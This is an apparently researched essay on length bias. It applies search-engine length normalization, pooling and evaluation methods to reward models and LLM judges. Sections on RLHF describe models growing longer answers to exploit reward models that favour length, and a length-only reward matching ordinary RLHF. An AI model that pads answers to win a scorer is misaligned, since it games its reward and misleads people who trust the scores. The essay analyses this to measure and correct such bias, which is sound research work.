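# Length normalization from search engines, applied to reward models and LLM judges

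## How search engines and reward models score text, and why length affects both

Length normalization adjusts a text's score for its length. Search researchers adopted it because ranking formulas tend to score long documents too high. The same problem later appeared in the scoring of language models' answers, both by reward models, which learn from recorded preferences to give an answer a number, and by LLM judges, which are language models instructed to grade answers. A scorer has a length bias if it rates texts of equal quality differently because of their length. Many reward models and judges favour long answers, while some newer ones penalize answers for being long even when they are correct.

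Whether the length corrections used in search engines will work on reward models and LLM judges depends on how similar these systems are. Judging that requires knowing how each one computes a score.

### Scoring a document

A classic search engine ignores word order and treats a document as a list of terms (words, usually reduced to their stems) with a count for each. It computes a weight for each query term that occurs in the document and adds these weights to get the document's score. In *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) derive this sum from probability theory, assuming that terms occur independently of one another within the relevant documents and within the irrelevant ones. Real language violates this assumption, as they concede, but the method still works well.

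Two quantities go into the weight. Term frequency, or tf, is the number of times the term occurs in the document: nine mentions of "tariff" are better evidence that a document is about tariffs than one mention is. The other quantity is the term's rarity in the whole collection, since a word that occurs almost everywhere does little to separate good documents from bad. The usual measure of rarity is inverse document frequency, or idf, which Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, traces to a proposal of 1972. One common form is

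idf = log( (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n the number that contain the term. In a collection of 743,000 documents, a term that occurs in 100 of them has an idf of about 8.9 (with natural logarithms), and a term that occurs in 100,000 has about 1.9. One rare word is worth nearly five common ones.

The traditional weight is tf times idf, so the tenth occurrence of a word adds as much as the first. Robertson and Walker (1994), in *Some Simple Effective Approximations to the 2–Poisson Model for Probabilistic Weighted Retrieval*, replaced tf with tf / (k1 + tf), where k1 is a constant set by trial. This fraction rises quickly and then flattens, so repeating a word can't raise the score without limit. With k1 at 1, one occurrence counts 0.5, two count 0.67 and ten count 0.91.

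Document length affects the score even though it isn't an explicit input. *Pivoted Document Length Normalization* (Singhal, Buckley and Mitra, 1996) gives two reasons. First, long documents repeat the same terms, which raises term frequencies. Appending a copy of a document to itself doubles every term count, and therefore its score under plain tf times idf, without making it more informative. Second, long documents contain more distinct terms, so they match more query terms. A document of several hundred thousand words will contain much of almost any thirty-word query, largely by chance, whatever the document is about.

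A ceiling on term frequency reduces the first effect but not the second. An older method divided each term's count by the largest count in the document. The 1996 paper criticizes it on similar grounds, because it dealt only with repetition and still favoured long documents. The paper's own method, pivoted normalization, leaves the scores of documents of about average length unchanged and adjusts the scores of shorter and longer ones.

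### Verbosity and scope

How much to lower a long document's score depends on why it is long. Robertson and Walker proposed two explanations. Under the verbosity hypothesis, a long document covers the same material as a short one but uses more words. Under the scope hypothesis, it covers more material, and in the extreme case it is several unrelated short documents joined together.

If verbosity is the whole story, length carries no information about relevance. Each word in the document has the same chance of being the query term however long the document runs, so a document of double length should have double the occurrences with nothing more to say. The natural treatment is to divide the counts by length. Robertson and Walker got this effect by stretching the constant in their fraction:

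tf / (k1 × d/Δ + tf)

Here d is the document's length and Δ is the average length in the collection. When k1 is 1, a document of average length scores 0.5 for one occurrence of a term, and a document twice as long must contain the term twice to score the same.

Under the scope hypothesis, dividing by length makes the ranking worse. Suppose an article of average length mentions tariffs twice, which earns it 0.67, and someone then joins it to a football report of equal length. The combined document contains all the same information about tariffs, but the formula now gives it 2 / (2 + 2), or 0.5, so it ranks lower. To handle scope, Robertson and Walker suggested leaving the counts alone and splitting documents into passages, so that the engine ranks passages instead of whole documents. They admitted that this was hard to combine with dividing by length, and they assumed the verbosity hypothesis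 throughout their experiments.

Real collections hold both kinds of long document, and many documents are a mix of the two. Robertson and Walker noticed that some of the long news items in their test data read like short items strung together. Robertson and Zaragoza conclude that a search engine should normalize softly, between dividing fully by length and not dividing at all.

The distinction also applies fairly well to a chatbot's answers. An answer may be long because it restates the question and repeats its conclusion, or because it covers a case that a shorter answer left out. A correction based only on word count will treat both answers the same way.

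### Test collections and average precision

Search researchers could argue productively about such formulas because they shared a way to test them, called a test collection. It consists of documents, queries, and relevance judgments, which record whether a document is relevant to a query. Robertson and Walker used a collection from TREC, a series of conferences at which research groups ran their systems on the same material. Their collection held about 743,000 newspaper articles, patents, technical abstracts and US government notices, ranging from a line or two to several hundred thousand words. A panel of experts judged the documents that participating systems had ranked near the top. For each of 150 topics, they found between one and more than a thousand relevant documents, with an average of 281.

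The standard score for a ranking is average precision. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* defines it as an average over all the relevant documents. Each one contributes the share of results down to its rank that are relevant, or zero if the engine never retrieved it. If a query has three relevant documents and the engine ranks one first, ranks another fourth and misses the third, the average precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 0.5. Researchers then take the mean over many queries.

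Robertson and Walker tested their fraction on fifty topics, with and without the length adjustment, against a baseline that used idf alone and ignored term frequency. With the shorter queries, which averaged about thirty words, the baseline scored 0.199, the unadjusted fraction 0.214, and the adjusted fraction 0.300. With longer queries of about eighty words, the scores were 0.085, 0.074 and 0.263, so counting term frequency without correcting for length was slightly worse than ignoring it. Robertson and Walker attributed the size of the gain from the length adjustment to the very wide spread of document lengths in the collection. When all documents are equally long, the two versions of the fraction give identical scores.

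### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model has no term weights to add up. In the usual design, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, developers take a language model and attach a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label that records which of the two a person (or sometimes another model) preferred. The link between labels and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons published in 1952:

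P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The r's are the two rewards and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the data.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data therefore determine the rewards only up to a shift that may differ from one prompt to the next. An answer with a reward of 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer with a reward of 1 on another. Search scores have a similar limit, because Robertson and Zaragoza's derivation drops every component that does not affect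 the order of documents for a given query.

Length enters a search engine's score through arithmetic that anyone can trace, whereas a reward model learns to respond to length during training. If the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, or if length is easier to learn than quality, the network can come to use length as a proxy for quality. A reward model has no term count to divide by document length, so a correction has to be applied to the finished score, the training data or the network's internals.

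An LLM judge needs no training of its own. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how such judges are commonly set up. The prompt contains the text to evaluate and some instructions, and the judge replies with a score (often from 1 to 10), with yes or no, or with a choice between two answers, sometimes with a tie as a third option. One scoring prompt reproduced in the survey lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail as the criteria. A longer answer has more room for detail, so the instructions themselves can cause length to affect the judgment, apart from any bias in the model.

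### Selecting and training with the score

The simplest use of such a score is best-of-N selection, which samples N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main uses of reward models, along with data filtering and automated red-teaming (the search for inputs that make a model misbehave). It is also the use most like search, because it ranks a fixed set of texts and takes the top one. A small bias can matter a good deal here, since a tiny bonus for length is enough to decide which of sixteen equally good answers wins.

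Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, goes further and uses the score to change the language model. Developers first train a reward model on preferences. They then let the language model produce answers and adjust it, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), so as to raise

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved, and the constant β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The comparison with search is weakest on adaptation, because a model in training adapts to its scorer, while documents mostly do not.

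By 2023 several groups had noticed that answers grew longer under RLHF, and had mostly dismissed it as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of RLHF's benefit came from length. (Prasann Singhal, of the University of Texas at Austin, is the first author; Amit Singhal, then at Cornell, was first author of the 1996 search paper.) They used seven-billion-parameter models and three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions from StackExchange) and RLCD (conversations). They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length. An answer of the target length got the full reward of 1, and the reward fell in proportion to the answer's distance from the target, which was 156 tokens (words or pieces of words) for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD.

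A panel of twelve simulated annotators, all language models, compared the results with answers from the model before training. In the table, 50% means no improvement. The last column shows a check without training, in which eight answers are sampled from the starting model and the longest is kept.

| Data | Ordinary RLHF | Length-only reward | Longest of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
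| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the measured gain. Prasann Singhal and colleagues raise the possibility that the simulated annotators themselves favor long answers, but the last column is evidence that this isn't the full explanation. On WebGPT, the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than they won, while the answers from length-only training averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. The contrast is sharper on RLCD. Training on length therefore changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect the divergence penalty, which discourages rambling and repetition and may have pushed the model to add description instead. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it barely moved on Stack. Some of the added length may have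 been what Robertson and Walker call scope.

The same paper also tested ordinary RLHF with the learned reward. It sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within a band, where length hardly varies. The rise within bands was only 2% of the total rise in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack, where the starting answers were already near the maximum length and had little room to grow.

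These were small models and early reward models, so the result is best read as history. Reward models still have a length bias, but its direction now varies between models. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics, using correct answers of about 171 words and padded versions of about 477. All five had a length-related bias. The oldest design favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards verbosity, penalized the padded answers, sometimes so heavily that they ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

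### How the parts correspond

Most parts of a search experiment have a counterpart in the scoring of answers. The labels correspond least closely, since a relevance judgment is a yes or no about one document and a preference label compares two answers. The candidates also differ, because a search engine picks from an existing collection while a language model writes new answers for every prompt.

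| Search | Reward models and LLM judges |
|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Document | Answer |
| Sum of term weights | Reward, or the judge's grade or choice |
| Relevance judgment | Preference label |
| Retrieved set | Selected answers, as in best-of-N |

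## Measure the bias: compare the lengths a scorer selects with the lengths of good texts

Long documents may be relevant more often than short ones, so a search engine that returns many of them isn't necessarily biased. In their 1996 paper, Amit Singhal and colleagues therefore compared the lengths of the relevant documents in a test collection with the lengths of the retrieved documents, to see at which lengths the two distributions differed.

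### The binning method

They used fifty queries and 741,856 documents from TREC, and proceeded as follows.

1. Sort the documents by length in bytes and cut the list into bins of 1,000. This gives 742 bins, the last of which holds the longest 856 documents. The median length in each bin marks its place on the plot.
2. List every pair of a query and a document relevant to it. There were 9,805 such pairs. Count the pairs whose document lies in each bin and divide by 9,805.
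3. Run the queries and keep the top 1,000 documents for each, which makes 50,000 pairs of a query and a retrieved document. Count these by bin too and divide by 50,000.

The result is two conditional probabilities for each bin:

P(document in bin i | document is relevant) = relevant pairs in bin i / 9,805

P(document in bin i | document is retrieved) = retrieved pairs in bin i / 50,000

The relevant shares, plotted against length, form the relevance pattern, and the retrieved shares form the retrieval pattern. If length were unrelated to relevance, every full bin would hold about 0.13% of the relevant pairs and the relevance pattern would be flat. An engine can be sound even if the relevance pattern isn't flat, because length bias is the gap between the two patterns. The engine returns documents of a given length too often where the retrieval pattern is above the relevance pattern, and too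 rarely where it is below.

A textbook account, Stanford NLP's *Pivoted normalized document length*, plots something slightly different, namely the fraction of documents in each bin that are relevant. Bayes' rule connects the two versions:

P(bin | relevant) = P(relevant | bin) × P(bin) / P(relevant)

When all bins hold the same number of documents, P(bin) is constant and the two curves have the same shape. If each bin instead covered an equal range of lengths, such as 500 bytes, the relevance pattern would mostly show which lengths are common in the collection. The ratio of the retrieval pattern to the relevance pattern would not have this problem, because P(bin) cancels.

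A single bin contains only about 13 relevant pairs on average, and chance alone would move that count by more than a quarter. Amit Singhal and colleagues smoothed the plot by averaging 24 neighbouring bins into one point, which left 31 points. Each point combines roughly 317 relevant pairs, so chance would move it by about 6% if the pairs were independent, but they aren't quite. A query with a thousand relevant documents supplies a tenth of all the relevant pairs, so one unusual topic can change the shape of the curve.

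### What the curves showed about cosine scoring

The scoring method under test was cosine normalization, then the most common length correction in engines that represent documents as lists of term weights. It divides each weight in a document by

√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_t²)

where the w's are the weights of the document's t distinct terms. A long document has more terms and often larger weights, so its divisor is larger.

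The curves showed that this divisor penalized long documents too heavily. Cosine scoring retrieved short documents more often than their share of the relevant documents warranted, and long ones less often. Researchers had long suspected this bias, and the plot also showed at which lengths it occurred. The exception was documents above 20,000 bytes, more than six times the average size, which were retrieved slightly too often. Amit Singhal and colleagues found this by plotting the last twenty bins individually. In the smoothed plot, those twenty bins make up nearly all of a single point, so smoothing can hide a bias that affects only extreme lengths.

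They then repeated the comparison on six collections from TREC, including Associated Press and Wall Street Journal articles, with between 80 and 200 queries each. The relevance patterns differed widely between collections, but in all six the scorer selected too many short documents and too few long ones. A fault that recurs across collections can be measured on one and corrected on another, so each new collection doesn't need its own relevance judgments.

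Matching curves don't prove that a scorer is good. An engine that picked documents at random, but in the right proportions of length, would match the relevance pattern and still be useless. The curves can reveal a length bias, but a separate measure, such as average precision, is needed to tell whether removing the bias improves the ranking. There is also no universal relevance pattern to aim for. Stanford NLP gives the example of a company's answers to frequently asked questions, where relevance may have little to do with length.

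### The same plot for a reward model

The method needs three things: a set of candidate texts, a record of which are good, and a scorer that selects. Fein and colleagues had all three in one of their experiments. They took 807 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, sampled 64 answers to each from a small language model, and let each reward model pick its highest-scoring answer. A program can check whether an answer to such a question is correct. They used this material to report correlations and accuracy, but it would also serve for a pair of length curves:

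1. Sample many answers to each prompt and record their lengths.
2. Mark each answer as good or not. Mathematics allows automatic checks and so does code, while open-ended prompts require human labels.
3. Score all the answers and keep the top one for each prompt.
4. Plot the share of good answers and the share of selected answers that fall in each length bin.

The search procedure has to be adapted for answers to prompts. In search, all queries draw on the same collection, so the same document lengths are always available. Answer lengths depend on the prompt, and a request for a date will produce shorter answers than a request for an essay. If all answers are sorted by length in one list, the bins largely separate kinds of prompt. It is better to bin answers by their length rank within each prompt. With 64 answers per prompt, for example, the first bin could hold the eight shortest answers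 to each prompt and the last bin the eight longest.

The other change concerns weighting. Suppose an easy question has answers of about 100 words, 60 of which are correct, and a hard question has answers of about 300 words, 4 of which are correct. Of the 64 correct answers, only 6% are long. A reward model that picks a correct answer to both questions selects one short and one long answer, so 50% of its selections are long, and a plot by absolute length would make a faultless scorer look heavily biased. The remedy is to give each prompt the same total weight:

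relevance pattern in bin i = average over prompts of (good answers in bin i / all good answers to that prompt)

Prompts without a single good answer have to drop out of both curves.

A weak scorer can also produce a gap, even if length doesn't affect its scores. A scorer that chose at random would have a flat retrieval pattern. If good answers tended to be long, that flat line would run below the relevance pattern at the long end, which could look like a bias against long answers. A retrieval pattern between the flat line and the relevance pattern may therefore reflect only poor judgment. A pattern that overshoots the relevance pattern, or departs from the flat line in the opposite direction from it, is much better evidence that length itself affects the score.

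For an LLM judge that compares two answers at a time, two bins are enough, one for the longer answer and one for the shorter. Suppose the longer answer is better in 55% of pairs and the judge picks it in 70%. The judge then picks the longer answer 15 points too often, measured from the 55% rather than from the 50% that random choice would give.

### How many prompts and labels it takes

The retrieval pattern is the noisier curve because each prompt contributes only one selected answer. With eight bins, if length doesn't affect selection, each bin's expected share of the selected answers is 12.5%, with a standard error of √(0.125 × 0.875 / number of prompts).

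| Prompts | 95% range around a share of 12.5% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ± 6.5 points |
| 400 | ± 3.2 points |
| 807 | ± 2.3 points |
| 4,200 | ± 1.0 point |

A few hundred prompts are therefore enough to detect a scorer that takes a quarter of its selections from the longest eighth of answers, but detecting a bias of two or three percentage points takes thousands. Adding prompts helps more than sampling more answers per prompt, since answers to the same prompt share its difficulty and subject. For the same reason, error bars should come from resampling whole prompts rather than single answers.

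A program can easily assign the 51,648 labels that the GSM8K experiment needs, one for each answer. When people assign the labels, one option for reducing the work is to draw a single answer at random from each length bin for each prompt. With 400 prompts and eight bins, this takes 3,200 labels. If half the answers are good, the fraction of good answers in a bin then has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Labelling only the answers that the scorer selected would save more work, but it would give no information about good answers the scorer passed over.

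Adding labels reduces the error from small samples but not the error from mistaken labels. Suppose half of all answers are good, and the longest eighth holds 20% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, the measured share of good answers in that bin falls to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5, or 18.5%. This flattens the relevance pattern, so a scorer that followed the true pattern would appear to favour long answers slightly. Errors that depend on length, such as those of annotators who like long answers, are worse because they can tilt the pattern either way.

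### Why correlating score with length can mislead

Most work on reward models has used a simpler measure, the correlation between score and length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early example, plots reward against length for 4,000 answers from a language model and finds that longer answers tend to get higher rewards. This is a pooled correlation, since it mixes answers to many prompts.

A pooled correlation can have the opposite sign from the effect that matters. Take two prompts with three answers each:

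| Prompt | Lengths in words | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A: a brief factual question | 50, 60, 70 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 |
| B: a request for an explanation | 500, 520, 540 | 3.2, 3.1, 3.0 |

Over all six answers, the correlation between length and score is 0.99. Within each prompt it is −1, because every added word lowers the score. Best-of-three selection picks the 50-word answer for A and the 500-word answer for B, the shortest for each prompt. Someone who saw only the pooled correlation would add a length penalty to a scorer that already gives higher scores to shorter answers to the same prompt.

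The problem comes from comparing scores across prompts, because preference training doesn't determine how they should compare, as the previous section explained. Subtracting 2 from every score for prompt B doesn't change which answer is chosen, but it lowers the pooled correlation from 0.99 to −0.05. Subtracting 4 instead lowers it to nearly −1. The within-prompt correlation is −1 in all three cases.

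A within-prompt correlation is the correlation between length and score among the answers to one prompt, averaged over prompts. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues measured it for early reward models, using eight answers per prompt, and found 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. These models depended strongly on length even among answers to the same question.

The choice of measure matters more for newer models. Lamparth and colleagues compared pooled and within-prompt correlations between length and score, using 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. The mean absolute correlation across five reward models was 0.316 when pooled and 0.103 within prompts, so about two thirds of the apparent dependence on length disappeared when answers were compared only with others to the same prompt. They argue that the within-prompt figure is the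 more relevant one, because best-of-N selection never compares answers to different prompts.

Fein and colleagues give figures for each model. The pooled column in the next table gives rank correlations on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, so their sizes are only roughly comparable with those in the other columns.

| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench2 | Within prompts, AlpacaEval | Within prompts, GSM8K |
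|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |

All five pooled correlations are clearly positive, but three of the five models have a negative correlation within prompts on at least one dataset. With 64 answers per prompt and 512 prompts, chance alone produces an error of about 0.006 in the average within-prompt correlation, and real differences between prompts add to that. The −0.061 for AllenAI-Llama-8B is too far from zero to be only noise, but the −0.005 for Skywork-Qwen-8B on GSM8K could easily be zero.

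The within-prompt correlation, unlike the length curves, still doesn't use good answers as a reference, and zero is not always its correct value. In another of Fein and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, the wrong answers averaged 184 words and the correct ones 171, so a scorer that rewarded only correctness would show a slightly negative correlation. The correlation also covers all the candidates, whereas selection depends on the few with the highest scores. It requires no labels, so it is a sensible first check, but it is a poor target for a correction.

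### Short and long versions of the same answer

The length curves and the correlations both use naturally occurring answers, in which length varies along with tone, detail and correctness. A controlled test changes the length deliberately. The padded mathematics answers mentioned in the previous section came from such a test. Fein and colleagues sampled a language model 100 times on each GSM8K question and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. They then told the same model to rewrite the correct answer at two to three times the length or more, while keeping the final result the same. For each reward model, they counted how often the original correct answer outscored the incorrect one, and how often the longer version did. An unbiased scorer would prefer the correct answer equally often in both cases.

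This design holds the question and the correctness fixed and needs no human judgment of quality. The comparison with a wrong answer also shows whether the bias is large enough to change a decision, which a difference in raw reward does not. But the test can't show how long good answers usually are, or how often a scorer receives a tripled answer in practice. It also doesn't isolate length completely. The instruction asked for more explanation, more detail on each step and additional context, so the long version may cover more material as well as being wordier.

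Rewriting a text to change one attribute can also change others unintentionally. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* with an attribute that should not affect a reward, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors to the reviews that did, then told a language model to change only the opening. The model also corrected the errors. In one case the original scored −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6, which made it look as if beginning with a vowel lowered the reward by two points.

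The remedy is to rewrite twice. When the model changed that review back to a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites was zero. For length, the procedure shortens a long answer, lengthens the shortened version, and compares the two rewrites instead of using the original. It lengthens a short answer first and then shortens it. Any other change the rewriting model tends to make, such as tidying the grammar, affects both rewrites and cancels out.

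Reber and colleagues tested this on a classifier that scores film reviews for positive sentiment, and whose scores should depend little on length. They selected reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. As this correlation grew, directly comparing long and short reviews gave a larger estimate of the length effect, the estimate from a single rewrite drifted negative, and the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero. On real reward models, the direct comparison gave much larger length effects than double rewriting, and they suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

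That conclusion seems too strong for current models, since Fein and colleagues held the question and the correctness fixed and still found an effect of length in all five reward models they tested. But their long answers were rewrites and their short ones were originals, so the gap includes whatever else the rewriting changed. Shortening each long version again and comparing the two rewrites would remove some of those other differences, but not all, because they cancel completely only if rewriting causes the same unwanted changes in both directions. That is doubtful for length, since a model has to invent material to lengthen an answer but choose what to leave out to shorten one.

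## Check whether the reference labels favour length themselves

When we compare the length curves, we assume the relevance pattern is correct and attribute any gap to the scorer, which is fair only if the labels are sound. If too many of the texts labelled good are long, a scorer with the same bias will pass the test, and an unbiased scorer will appear to score long texts too low. Search researchers found this problem in their own test collections. It came from how documents were chosen for judging, not from the judgments themselves.

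### How pooling can favour long documents

Nobody can read a million documents for every query, so TREC's organizers used pooling, which *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes in detail. Many search systems run the same query, and the organizers merge the top-ranked documents from each into a single list, the pool. Assessors judge only the pool, and everything outside it counts as irrelevant. For Aquaint, a collection of 1,033,461 news stories, 50 runs each contributed their top 55 documents per query, so the assessors saw at most 2,750 documents for a query, or 0.27% of the collection.

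Pooling works if the pool catches nearly all the relevant documents, or at least a fair sample of them. Suppose a query has 100 short and 100 long relevant documents, and the contributing systems favour long ones. The pool might include 80 of the long documents but only 40 of the short ones. The judgments would then list 120 relevant documents, two thirds of them long instead of half. Anyone who tunes a new engine to match that pattern will copy the contributing systems' bias.

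Buckley and colleagues found a similar bias in Aquaint, towards the words in a query's title instead of towards length. Most runs ranked documents containing those words first, so those documents filled the pool. One unusual run built its queries from 250 terms taken from relevant documents in an older collection, and found about 405 relevant documents that no other run had contributed. When they removed these documents from the judgments and scored the run again, its mean average precision (MAP) fell from 0.266 to 0.202. On several earlier collections, the same test had changed scores by only 0.5% to 2.2% on average. Long documents are more likely to contain the title words, so a pool biased towards those words could also favour length.

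### Are long documents really more relevant?

The scope hypothesis, in its statistical form, holds that longer documents are more likely to be relevant. Several studies had supported it with data from test collections, assuming that the relevance judgments were complete. Losada, Azzopardi and Baillie (2008) dropped that assumption in *Revisiting the Relationship between Document Length and Relevance*. They compared the lengths of all documents, those pooled for assessment, and those judged relevant. They concluded that the earlier support was an artefact of pooling, because the pools had favoured long documents before any assessor saw them.

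*The relationship between retrievability bias and retrieval performance* (McLellan, 2019) makes a similar comparison on four TREC collections. The table gives average document lengths.

| Collection | All documents | Pool | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquaint (news) | 439 | 623 | 583 |
| CC (news) | 420 | 3,913 | 1,280 |
| DotGov (web) | 1,108 | 2,056 | 2,175 |
| DG2 (web) | 617 | 6,737 | 2,903 |

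The first and last columns show that relevant documents are much longer than average, but the pools are longer than average too. In three of the four collections, the relevant documents are shorter than the pool they came from, so assessors there were not picking out the longest documents they saw.

The comparison with the pool is also biased, in the opposite direction. If the contributing systems favour length, long documents can enter the pool with weaker content than short ones, so a larger share of them will be irrelevant. Relevant documents would then be shorter than the pool average even if length were unrelated to relevance. The true rate of relevance could be flat or rise slightly with length. To find out, assessors would have to judge a random sample of documents at every length, including documents that no system ranked highly.

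Losada and colleagues also found that the bias affected comparisons between search systems when they used MAP, while bpref (binary preference) was fairly robust. MAP treats an unjudged document as irrelevant. Suppose a query has two documents judged relevant, and an engine ranks them second and third, below a short document that nobody judged. Its average precision is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.58, even if the short document is excellent. Bpref ignores unjudged documents and lowers an engine's score only for ranking judged irrelevant documents above relevant ones, so the same ranking scores a perfect 1. An engine also gains less from favouring length under bpref, since many of the judged irrelevant documents are long too.

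Losada and colleagues advise against tuning retrieval models to favour long documents and urge designers of new collections to guard against length bias when building the pool. Their advice conflicts with an earlier finding, cited in *Fairly Retrieving Documents of All Lengths*, that performance improves substantially when retrieved documents match relevant ones in length. But if the judgments come from a biased pool, that gain is partly circular, because the same judgments are used to set the target lengths and to score performance. The 1996 study of pivoted normalization used TREC judgments for both purposes, so its finding that cosine scoring retrieved too few long documents may be somewhat exaggerated. Losada and colleagues removed evidence for the scope hypothesis but did not prove it false. Their advice is a sensible default when nobody has judged an unbiased sample.

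Wilkie and Azzopardi (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias*, examined the same circularity in a different way. They generated between 450,000 and 620,000 two-word queries from each of three news collections and counted how often each document reached the top 100 results. This count, called retrievability, measures how easy a document is to find regardless of the query. They then varied the length settings of three scoring formulas and compared the average retrievability of documents judged relevant to a TREC topic with that of documents judged irrelevant to it.

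With BM25, a widely used successor to Robertson and Walker's formula, the ratio of the two averages correlated with MAP at 0.71 to 0.91. The correlation was 0.83 to 0.95 for a formula based on language modelling, and ranged from −0.44 to 0.70 for a third formula, PL2. For the first two formulas, the settings that scored best already favoured the relevant documents before the engine received the real query. Some of that advantage may be justified, since a substantial article is useful for more queries than a two-line notice. Wilkie and Azzopardi warn that tuning a formula to favour these documents could still harm results on other topics.

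This experiment suggests an easy test for reward models, which is to attach answers from a preference dataset to unrelated prompts and count how often the model still scores the preferred answer higher. Agreement well above 50% means the labels can be partly predicted from the answers alone. Length is a likely cause, though fluent writing would have the same effect.

### Measures that ignore reading time

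MAP gives equal credit for a relevant page and a relevant book. *A Retrievability Analysis* (Wilkie and Azzopardi, 2014) compares it with measures that account for the reader's effort. One of these, time-biased gain, estimates how much relevant material a user finds over time. Wilkie and Azzopardi set its parameters by timing twelve people as they judged search results. For the Aquaint collection, they used 0.03 seconds per word plus a fixed 7 seconds per document. At that rate, a 400-word story takes 19 seconds and a 4,000-word report takes 127, so if both earn the same credit, the story is the better result.

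Wilkie and Azzopardi tested four scoring formulas on five collections and measured how unequally each setting spread retrievability over the documents. Under MAP, the correlation between inequality and performance ranged from −0.99 to 0.88, so a more even spread sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Under time-biased gain, the correlation was negative in all twenty cases and statistically significant in seventeen. They attribute the difference to the long relevant documents in these collections, because favouring them raises MAP, but under time-biased gain the time spent reading them offsets the benefit. McLellan later found that the BM25 setting with the most even spread could lower MAP by more than 10%.

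The result partly follows from the definition, since a measure that penalises words will favour engines that return fewer of them. It still shows that the best length correction depends on what the score is meant to value. The same question applies to preference labels, because an annotator who picks the more complete of two answers may be right about completeness, while a user in a hurry would have preferred the other one.

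### How often annotators choose the longer answer

Preference data avoid one weakness of pooling, because annotators see both answers in a pair and nobody has to guess about unjudged ones. But selecting among the pairs can still distort the relevance pattern. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examined methods for choosing the most useful training pairs from a large set of human preferences. As two of the methods kept fewer pairs, the share in which the annotator had chosen the shorter answer rose. Filtering changed the relevance pattern even though the annotators' decisions stayed the same, so it is worth plotting the pattern again after any filtering.

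The larger concern is that annotators may favour length themselves. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four LLM judges compare four models' summaries of 200 articles, showing each pair in both orders. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. The length of these summaries was not controlled, so if one model wrote summaries that were both longer and better, part of the 74% reflects quality.

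Judges differ in how often they pick the longer answer. In *REPA* (2025), a study of answers in Russian, GigaChat Lite picked it in up to 57% of cases, depending on the type of error assessed, while two other models stayed below 40%. The longer answer may have been the worse one more often, and any ties would also lower the share, so the low figures don't necessarily show a preference for short answers.

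Human preferences for length are often mild. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the chosen answers in its human preference data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, and that length alone could not distinguish them. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found that both people and GPT-4o tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate, but that people tended to choose the shorter one when the difference was very large. An average over all pairs would hide that reversal, as would a straight line fitted to preference against length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticizes earlier corrections for reward models for assuming such a linear relationship.

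Comparing model labels with human labels is a common check, but it can't reveal a bias that both share. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which evaluates answers to questions about software code, a panel of language models and a panel of people agreed on 88% of comparisons between systems. The models' scores rose slightly relative to the human scores as answers got longer. The correlation was 0.18, so length explained about 3% of the variation in the gap between the scores. The models therefore favoured length only slightly more than the people did, but this doesn't show whether the people gave longer answers more credit than they deserved.

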